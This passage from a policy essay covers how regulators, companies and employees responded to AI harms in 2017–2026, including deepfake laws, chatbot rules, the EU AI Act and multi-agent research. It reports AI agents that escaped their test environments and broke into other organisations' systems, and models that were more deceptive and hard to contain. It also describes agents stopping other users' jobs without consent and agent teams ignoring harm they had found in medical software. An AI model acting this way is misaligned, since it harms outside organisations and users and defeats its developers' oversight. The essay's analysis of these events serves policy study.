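| Risks from general-purpose models, European Union | April 2021, AI Act proposed | AI Act, 2024 | August 2026 | 5 years 3 months |
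| AI agents entering outside systems, US federal government | April 2026, earliest incidents Anthropic found | None by early December 2026 | – | 8 months so far |

The European figure is not strictly a response lag, because the count starts with a proposal and not with an injury.

### Deepfakes, companion chatbots and the AI Act

In December 2017, the news site Motherboard reported that a Reddit user called "deepfakes" was using AI to put actresses' faces into pornographic videos. Deeptrace, an Amsterdam company that tracked AI-altered videos, counted 7,964 deepfakes online in December 2018 and 14,678 in autumn 2019, 96% of them pornographic. Virginia made it a crime to share pornographic deepfakes in July 2019, 19 months after Motherboard's report.

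Congress took much longer, but it spent little of that time on the law it eventually passed. About six and a half years went by before Senator Ted Cruz introduced the Take It Down Act in June 2024, although members of Congress had proposed other laws on deepfakes in the meantime. Cruz introduced it after a classmate of the Texas schoolgirl Elliston Berry had made fake nude pictures of her. President Trump signed it 11 months later. Publishing such an image became a federal crime immediately. Platforms had another year to set up a system for removing images within 48 hours of a valid request. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces this requirement.

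California responded faster to companion chatbots, which act as a friend or partner. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with a chatbot on the app Character.AI. His mother sued the company that October, and a year later California's governor signed SB 243, which she had supported. The law requires operators to have a procedure for users who mention suicide and to remind users they know to be children, at least every three hours, that the chatbot is a machine.

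The company and Google, the other main defendant, agreed to settle the lawsuit in January 2026, so no court decided whether the chatbot had caused the death. The starting date is also debatable, because a Belgian widow had blamed another chatbot for her husband's death in 2023, and counting from then would add nearly a year to the response time.

The European Union's rules for general-purpose models were a late addition to its AI Act. Developers of these models have had duties under the Act since August 2025, and those with the most powerful models must assess and reduce serious risks. But the European Commission could not fine developers for another year, and they have until August 2027 to bring models already on sale in August 2025 into compliance. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the duties for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, because the technical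 standards were not ready. Under its proposal, duties due to start in August 2026 could start as late as December 2027, and those for AI built into products such as medical devices could start as late as August 2028.

These delays are short compared with those for lead or asbestos. But a harm that doubled every six months would grow about 13-fold even in the 22 months California took to respond to harms from chatbots. There are no reliable counts to show whether deaths linked to chatbots grew nearly that fast.

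### The AI agents that left their tests

AI agents are systems that carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision. In 2026, several left the environments where developers were testing them and entered other organisations' computers.

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, disclosed on July 16 that an agent had broken into its systems. The software developer Willison notes that the company did not yet know which model was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the models were its own and had been running in an internal test. The cause was found quickly mainly because OpenAI recognised its own models' activity and came forward.

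*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), a disclosure by Anthropic, reports that the company began checking past tests on July 23, identified three incidents the next day, notified the affected organisations on July 27 and published its findings on July 30. Anthropic was still trying to reach one of the organisations, and the other two had not noticed anything. The earliest incidents had occurred in April, so nearly all of the delay came before anyone knew there was something to report.

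On August 5, *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (Constantin, 2026) covered more cases, newly disclosed by OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (Stokel-Walker) reports that agents in a British evaluation had taken unauthorised actions online, so tests outside the companies carry this risk too.

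California's law on serious AI incidents, SB 53, had been in force since January. But an official from the state's emergency office told a hearing on August 10 that the OpenAI incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The state's attorney general later announced an investigation. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 before it passed, but Constantin (2026) reported on August 24, in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, that the company had asked the state to strengthen the law.

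The White House acted 70 days after OpenAI's disclosure, on September 29. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary and says it covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

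The accord gained deadlines only on December 3, after officials from the president's AI task force met the six companies. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, each company has agreed that by December 31 it will form a team to monitor the safety of its models, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance. Stan points out that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

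The FTC opened an investigation over the summer. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the agency confirmed subpoenaing both companies in mid-October. It was looking for possible violations of consumer protection law and reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

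The European Commission gained its powers over general-purpose models on August 2, 12 days after OpenAI's disclosure. On October 14, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission's AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a second-hand account of that report, adds that the companies had volunteered documents but the office found them insufficient.

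In December, Bloomberg reported that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations. The investigations could open that month or in January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission confirmed only that it had asked questions and was assessing the replies.

### Questions, promises and rules

Governments therefore reacted to these incidents within months, but most of what they did placed no new limit on anybody's conduct.

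| Response | What the authorities can compel |
|---|---|
| White House accord and its deadlines | Nothing directly |
| FTC subpoenas | Documents and testimony |
| EU requests for information | Answers, if the request is a formal one |
| EU formal investigation (planned) | Changes in conduct, and fines of up to 3% of yearly sales, if the Commission finds a violation |
| California's SB 53 | Reports of the incidents it covers, and compliance with a company's own published safety plan |

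A subpoena can force a company to hand over evidence, but not to run its tests more safely. The FTC could go further only by showing that a company had broken an existing law. It might use the accord to do this, since a company that publicly promises an audit and then doesn't have one may be deceiving its customers. But the accord sets no deadline for the audit, so it would be hard to show that a company had broken its promise.

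The Commission's case is also uncertain. The AI Act exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market, and *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the Act does not cover the incidents, Europe had a regulator with real powers but a rule that did not cover the harm.

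### A model that OpenAI held back

Companies sometimes act before release. On September 28, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had abandoned its plan to release its GPT-6.1 Astra model in October. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at the company, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

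If OpenAI had wanted to go ahead, the clearest power to stop it lay inside the organisation. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release, a power that Delaware's attorney general secured in October 2025 as a condition of not opposing the company's restructuring. No American law required OpenAI to get a regulator's permission first.

Under SB 53, California could have acted only after the release, and only if it had broken OpenAI's own published safety plan. McGuireWoods (2025) explains that only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A model earning $10 million a day would bring in $1 million in under three hours.

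The European Commission has stronger powers. It can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model that poses serious risks, though only in the EU. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of annual sales, which would be $900 million for a company with sales of $30 billion. But the Commission has to learn of the danger first, and the developer has the results of tests on an unreleased model.

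OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so it mostly lost time by waiting, like the biologists who paused their work on recombinant DNA. A company without a replacement nearly ready would find the decision much harder. Shelving a model also protects only the public, not organizations that an unreleased model can harm. According to OpenAI, one of the models that entered Hugging Face's systems was a research prototype that it had never intended to release.

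### Whether to act on incomplete evidence

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls the choice governments face the "evidence dilemma". Measures based on weak evidence may prove useless or unnecessary, but if governments wait for strong evidence, a sudden advance may leave them no time to prepare. This is close to Collingridge's dilemma, but the report emphasizes how abruptly AI can improve. It describes the choice without recommending a policy.

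California's SB 53 lets AI companies design their own safety practices but requires them to disclose information that can guide later laws, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report. Government bodies then check the companies' claims. *Trust but Verify* calls the law a first step and recommends that California improve its ability to evaluate models and to collect reports of serious incidents. Its writers are well informed, but not all are outsiders. One has since joined Anthropic, and another now works at the state office that receives the incident reports.

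The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are more sceptical of early restrictions. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will change society over decades, because organisations adopt new tools slowly even when the tools improve fast, and that this leaves time to correct mistakes. They oppose confining powerful AI to a few licensed developers. They consider such limits hard to enforce, and dangerous because everyone would then depend on those few firms' safeguards.

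Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, which means preparing in advance to limit the damage from harms that nobody can predict. For example, a developer can't reliably stop a model from writing a fraudulent email, because the model lacks information about what the email is for, but email providers can filter out the fraud. They also support incident reporting, whistleblower protection and stronger defences against attack, all of which a government would have to arrange before the harm.

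The events of 2026 offer evidence for both sides. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, with the help of its own AI models, as an advocate of resilience would hope. However, the two organisations that Anthropic reached had noticed nothing. Businesses may adopt AI slowly, but that offered no protection here because these agents did their damage before any customer had adopted them.

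Others would rely mainly on existing law. Fraud, negligence and false advertising are unlawful whatever tools people use, so courts and agencies can act without waiting for a legislature. Sewell Setzer's mother sued Character.AI eight months after his death, and the company announced new safety measures the same day. It stopped offering open-ended chats to under-18s in November 2025, before SB 243 took effect. The FTC also used powers it already had to issue its subpoenas.

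But existing law has gaps. Many state laws against sharing intimate pictures without consent covered only real pictures, which left victims of deepfakes without a remedy. The main federal law against hacking generally requires that a person intended to enter a system without permission. When an AI agent does this against its developer's wishes, it is hard to identify a person who intended it.

Some politicians and advocates think governments need new powers sooner. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, had earlier written a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. Mission Local reports that the bill would have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut models down. Wiener now says that critics who called the dangers hypothetical were wrong and that SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face incident. Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's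 law on advanced AI, compared the question to national security, where "you don't wait for an attack and then decide what to do".

SB 1047 probably would have forced an earlier report, but it is less clear that it would have prevented the intrusion. Its requirement to hire auditors would have started only in January 2026, and the first yearly audits might not have finished by the summer. Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, two members of Congress who had opposed the bill, told Mission Local that they had no regrets. Khanna wants a federal body to regulate the kind of training he blames for the incident. Newsom's office replied that SB 53 was designed to be updated as threats change.

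### Which delay each remedy would shorten

The proposed remedies work at different points between a harm and an enforced rule, so they compete less than their supporters sometimes suggest.

| Remedy | Delay it can shorten | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Deadlines for reporting incidents | Officials' delay in learning of a harm | Covers only listed incidents that the developer has found |
| Commitments triggered by test results | Time spent debating what to do about new evidence | Companies write the commitments and can change them |
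| Liability | The wait for a legislature to pass a rule | Victims must find and prove the cause |
| Approval before release | The wait for somebody to be hurt | Misses harm during development |

AI companies' promises to report incidents are uneven. The Future of Life Institute (2025), an advocacy group that compares developers' safety practices, found in November that OpenAI had formal plans for responding to incidents, but it found no information on a Google DeepMind framework for reporting serious incidents.

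SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, according to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025). Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developers to get around their controls also counts if this raises the risk of catastrophe, unless it happens during an evaluation. Developers therefore don't have to report an agent that breaks into a company's computers during a test and injures nobody.

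This gap was partly deliberate. An analysis by the California State Assembly shows that late changes to the state's AI safety bill cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and limited some reportable incidents to those that actually cause harm. Reports of those incidents can't give much warning before the first injury. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, noted at the time that New York's bill also covered incidents that could have led to serious harm.

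New York's governor signed that bill, the RAISE Act, in December 2025, after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. It takes effect in January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the two laws with a third in Illinois, which also covers incident reporting. In Europe, a voluntary code that OpenAI and Anthropic have signed gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

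A shorter reporting deadline would have changed little in Anthropic's case. The company published its findings six days after identifying the incidents, but about three months after the earliest of them. To get such incidents identified sooner, a rule would have to make developers monitor their tests and search the records. OpenAI, by contrast, had acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May, according to Mission Local. A duty to report near misses might have alerted officials weeks earlier, depending on what OpenAI understood at the time.

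A company can promise in advance that if tests show a model has a certain dangerous ability, it will not release the model until particular safeguards are ready. That way, the argument over how to respond takes place before anyone has a financial stake in a specific product. The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that such commitments can have an effect. But OpenAI's April 2025 framework allows the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, which is when the commitment would matter most.

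SB 53 gives these promises some legal force by holding companies to their own published plans, but a company can limit what it is held to by promising less. Legislators could set the triggers themselves, though they would have to choose tests that stay meaningful as models change.

Large AI companies look fairly suitable for liability by Shavell's tests, since they know more about their models than regulators do and can pay for most accidents. But they could not pay for a catastrophe, and victims of smaller harms may never discover who caused them. Hugging Face learned from OpenAI whose models were responsible, and the organisations Anthropic contacted had not known they had a claim.

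**Approval before release** is the only one of the four remedies that could stop a product before the public uses it, as the FDA did with thalidomide. A regulator with that power could have kept GPT-6.1 Astra off the market even if OpenAI had wanted to sell it, but it would also delay harmless models.

Requiring approval for products would not have prevented the intrusions of 2026, because they happened during testing. To regulate testing, a government would have to license it directly, much as American laboratories must register before handling the most dangerous germs. A licence could require a secure test environment and an inspection before the first test. This power would be narrower than deciding which models people may use, and it would apply to a fairly small number of developers and their contractors.

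These measures do little unless someone checks compliance. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that California has no systematic way to verify that companies follow their plans and must depend on news reports, whistleblowers' tips and the attorney general's suspicions. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

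METR and Redwood Research, the outside AI safety organisations that examined the OpenAI incident, also depended on the company's permission. They could look at only 18 days of activity and agreed not to investigate how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded. An auditor with a legal right to the records would not have to accept such terms. Until California has one, a company's employees are best placed to tell the state that the company has broken its own safety plan. SB 53 protects employees who report certain dangers.

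## Informal pressure on AI developers and norms among AI agents

California's SB 53 does not protect safety staff who take their concerns to a reporter, or who resign and publish their reasons. Like a guest who complains about a locked exit, these employees enforce a norm and bear the consequences themselves. They can act before any rule covers the danger. Others who deal with an AI company can also pressure it by withholding something it needs.

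| Who | What they can withhold | What they give up | Who could replace them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | Skilled work | Pay, shares and influence from inside | Other engineers, and increasingly AI |
| Outside researchers | Safety tests and advice | Access to models and data | Less demanding testers |
| Customers | Fees | A useful tool | Other customers |
| Investors | New money | A possible return | Other investors |
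| Rival firms | Pressure to race | Sales and a technical lead | Any firm that keeps racing |

Employees look like the strongest of these groups, because few people can train the most advanced models. But their influence may be weakening. According to *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a public statement by AI company employees, the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. If they do automate it, they would need fewer researchers, and resignations would do them less harm.

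A boycott has to be large or long to hurt a company that is growing fast. If sales double every year and 5% of customers leave, the company makes up the loss in about four weeks. One large customer can achieve more by making a safety test a condition of buying. Investors have the most influence when a company needs new money. Selling existing shares has less effect because another investor buys them and the company loses no money directly, though a lower share price makes it harder to raise money later.

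### What followed when employees objected

Barrett (2026) reported in *AI safety shake-up* that several safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic left within about a week in February 2026. Someone who resigns to object gives up a job and can no longer take part in arguments inside the company. By September, Anthropic had removed from its charter a pledge to halt development if it could not control the risks, according to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026). Any influence worried employees had was not enough to keep that pledge in place.

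Signing a letter is much less risky. On July 28, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, and the total later reached 1,171. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow AI development if necessary. Stan (2026) points out in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist both signed, and both companies endorsed the letter. Few employees probably feared punishment for signing a letter their bosses supported, and it didn't commit the companies to do anything differently.

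The letter may still have been useful by showing people what others believed. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote in a comment on the letter that he signed it partly because it "helps establish common knowledge" that companies may need to coordinate. Employees who wrongly believe few colleagues share their worries will keep quiet, like the Oregon landlords who misjudged one another.

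In early September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years training models there and at OpenAI. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote in a post that Revkin (2026) reproduced in *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic*. Researchers had resigned with similar warnings before, but Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that this time important employees who were staying at Anthropic publicly agreed that the companies might be racing towards catastrophe.

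*Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of public attention over the following days. By September 12, Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, were both calling for AI development to slow down, as Huo (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down*, though calling for a general slowdown is different from slowing their own companies' work. The timing suggests that Coxon's resignation had some effect, but there were other pressures. Demonstrators had marched through San Francisco in July under the slogan "Stop the AI Race", the companies had disclosed the break-ins by their agents, and Amodei had already signed the employees' letter.

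The companies were still struggling with the same problem in late November. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed that the strongest unreleased models could be released safely. In internal tests, these models had been difficult or impossible to contain or control. Some insiders thought researchers could solve this, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Researchers also feared that executives would put profits first.

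Talking anonymously to a journalist is a kind of gossip, and anonymous accounts don't show how many of the companies' thousands of employees share these doubts.

Both companies described changes in response. OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted safety requirements that could delay releases, and Anthropic said it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. Unlike endorsing a letter, these are changes in conduct. But neither company attributed them to staff pressure, and executives may have reached the same conclusions as their staff from the same test results.

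Employees who succeed in blocking a release may also make it harder for everyone else to object. Mills reports a debate about keeping future models for internal use only. Customers and most outside researchers would then never see how those models behave, and employees would be almost the only people who could. Anthropic's spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", as the Hugging Face intrusion had shown.

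### Whether stigma could slow AI development

Some people expect much broader pressure. They argue that AI will anger many people by taking jobs, producing degrading sexual material or helping criminals commit violence. The public may then come to see working on AI as shameful, as many people see working for a tobacco company. AI researchers are used to being admired and have other well-paid options, so many would leave. Investors would worry about their reputations, and cloud companies, banks and law firms might refuse to work with AI developers. Governments would also find it easier to pass laws against something voters already condemned.

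Informal pressure on AI developers could work even if most people never punish anyone. A developer depends on a few suppliers of chips and computing power, so refusals from a handful of them could affect it more than the disapproval of millions of strangers. Stigma also takes most people little effort to impose, because they can just avoid someone.

One objection to informal pressure is that talented people and money will move to companies or countries where the stigma is weaker. The strength of this objection depends on how easily a developer can replace what it loses. Losing 50 experienced researchers could delay a project by months even if the company eventually hired 50 more, and its critics may only want a delay.

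Competition is a more serious difficulty. *Pacing the Frontier* describes companies and countries as being under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Suppose two companies each gain 6 if both slow down and nothing if both race. If only one slows down, it loses 4 and the other gains 3. If q is the chance that the rival slows down, slowing down is worth 6q − 4(1 − q), or 10q − 4, on average, and racing is worth 3q. Slowing down is better if q is above about 57%. A public promise or widespread disapproval of racing could raise q enough for both to slow down.

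If racing against a slower rival is worth 8 instead of 3, slowing down is never the better choice, even for a company that is sure its rival will slow down. Pressure then has to make racing less profitable for every serious competitor. Executives who say they would slow down if others did imply that the value is 3, but they would have good reason to say the same thing if it were 8.

Stigma can also drive away the people most likely to object. Imagine a company with 100 researchers, 30 of whom would speak up about a dangerous project. Public hostility persuades 20 of those 30 to leave, along with 10 of the others. If the company replaces them with people who don't mind the hostility, only 10 potential objectors remain. Outsiders who treat every employee as a wrongdoer may lose allies such as the staff who signed the July letter. Those employees may also become less willing to share what they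 know.

Condemning particular acts would avoid some of this. Scientists condemned He Jiankui's experiment without condemning genetics. People could similarly condemn a company for releasing a model that had failed its own safety tests, which would give cautious employees a clear rule to defend. But outsiders can apply that rule only if they learn the test results.

### Teams of agents in which nobody checks

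Employees can object only to what they see, and AI agents increasingly work in groups with no person watching each step. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) defines a norm by how people customarily express approval and disapproval of a behaviour. Agents that never react to one another's mistakes may all follow the same instructions without having a norm in this sense.

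*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents that behave well alone also behave well in a team. In one task, agents wrote software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software had to catch at least 95% of cases while keeping the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 patients in the test set, 28 had sepsis. Catching 95% of them meant treating at least 27 patients, for an average cost of at least $1,445, so the agents had to choose between catching enough cases and staying within budget.

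In some runs, a single agent built the software. In others, a manager agent divided the work among eight programmer agents, all running on the same Anthropic model. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' software than for the single agent's. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the difference was about 1 point. In a second task, building a news recommender that avoided misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. A developer therefore can't assume that a more capable model will make a safer team, or that a team that does well on one task will do well on another.

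Agents in the sepsis teams were less likely to test the finished software on patient records, and so less likely to discover that it missed sick patients. When they did discover this, they more often ignored it, explained it away or left it to another agent. The table shows the gain in the share of sepsis cases caught, in percentage points, under other arrangements compared with the ordinary team. The last column shows how much of that gain remains after adjusting statistically for whether any agent tested the software, found harm and tried to fix it.

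| Arrangement | Gain over ordinary team | Gain left after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 | 4 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26 | 6 |
| Team with a safety document | 15 | 14 |
| Team with both | 32 | 12 |

The safety lead was one of the eight programmers, was responsible for the whole system and could change anyone's work. The manager wrote the document before dividing up the job, to set out what the whole system had to achieve. The document did not lead to more testing, and Srinivasan and colleagues infer that it instead made each programmer more cautious. Using both the safety lead and the document worked most reliably, although for one model this only partly closed the gap on the news task.

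Telling each AI programmer that it was personally responsible for safety did not close the gap, and neither did having the agents review one another's work. This resembles the volunteer's dilemma, in which groups also did best when it was clear who should act.

The evidence that diffusion of responsibility caused the gap is good but incomplete. On the news task, testing and fixing explained the gap consistently for only one model. The researchers also used another Claude model to label the agents' behaviour and told it how each run had turned out. That information could have influenced its labels, despite instructions to rely on quotations. All the agents were Claude models, so other developers' models might behave differently.

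### Agents that serve different people

Those teams shared a goal, but agents may also meet while working for people who want different things. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) gave 4 to 16 researchers an agent each and had the agents share a computing budget too small for everyone's jobs. No agent was responsible for deciding which jobs mattered most. With Claude Opus 5, teams achieved 7% of the best possible result when the agents couldn't exchange messages and 30% when they could. A single coordinator acting for everyone achieved 64%.

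As teams grew from 4 agents to 16, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10% with Claude Sonnet 5 and from 82% to 25% with OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol. The number of active agents fell from about 2.6 to 1.6 with Claude but rose from about 3.3 to 4 with GPT. A bigger crowd helped in the street fights but not among the Claude agents, although the larger teams also had different jobs.

Agents running on GPT and Qwen models instead stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, so an agent could help the group while wronging the user whose job it stopped or shrank.

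No single remedy worked everywhere. A lead agent improved results on the computing budget task. When agents arranged group meals and trips, letting only a lead place the order made hardly any difference, because agents were placing orders before they had read one another's messages. With Opus 5, 73% of previously failed runs succeeded when software blocked an order until the agent had read its messages, compared with 46% when the researchers just ran them again. In a simulated clinic, instructions to book urgent patients the same day and to act on information from any caller raised Opus 5's success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%, compared with 84.3% with a coordinator.

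Deployed systems may do better or worse than these simulations. Both research teams deliberately built tasks in which the agents could not satisfy every demand, so the failure rates don't reliably indicate how often ordinary work goes wrong. A hospital would probably also have doctors examine a sepsis program before using it. However, real agents may run for weeks and meet agents from other companies, with nobody authorized to appoint a lead. Paliskara and colleagues mention a group of agents that hijacked a public wiki, but we can't tell from one incident how common these failures are.

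### Agents that write their own rules

If nobody can appoint a lead, agents might agree on rules and enforce them together. In *Internal vs. External*, Niranjani, Kumar and Phan (2026) compared rules that agents wrote for themselves with rules found by a computer search. Six agents running on one of OpenAI's models played a public goods game, a resource-gathering game on a grid, or a trading game. In some runs, the agents could propose rules every ten turns and adopt them by majority vote. In others, the rules came from an evolutionary search, which had tested many sets of rules beforehand and repeatedly varied the ones that produced the best results.

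In the public goods game, players could punish one another on the same terms as in many of the experiments with people. The search found the rule that agents should contribute all 10 of their tokens and punish anyone who gave less. In 30 runs across the three games, the deliberating agents never proposed that players pay to punish one another. They preferred minimum contributions, redistribution and general appeals to fairness.

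Niranjani and colleagues conclude that groups that govern themselves are reluctant to authorise sanctions against their own members. The evidence for this is weaker than it would be if all 30 runs had tested it, since only ten used the public goods game, the one setting described as letting players pay to punish. The agents also came up with a 5% penalty for low contributions, so they did not avoid sanctions altogether. Every ten rounds the game removed the poorest player, which gave agents a good reason not to spend tokens on punishment. The search could also test its rules repeatedly before the game, while the deliberating agents had only a few votes during it.

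The punishment rule was also less useful when the game changed. The scores in the table combine contributions to the fund, the share of agents that survived and the amount of free riding. The multiplier is the total number of tokens the fund pays out for each token contributed.

| Multiplier | No rules | Rules the agents wrote | Rules from the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.332 | 0.380 | 0.470 |
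| 1.0 | 0.422 | 0.465 | 0.475 |
| 0.75 | 0.513 | 0.536 | 0.477 |

The search had developed its rules for a multiplier of 1.5. When the multiplier was 0.75, the group lost a quarter of every token contributed, but the rules still required agents to contribute everything and punish anyone who held back. Punishment therefore enforced a harmful norm, as it had in one of the human experiments. Agents that wrote their own rules could see the new multiplier and adjust.

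Niranjani and colleagues suggest combining the two methods by starting with rules found by a search and letting the agents amend them. The agents could then drop a punishment rule that had become harmful, but a majority of free riders could also vote to drop one that was working.
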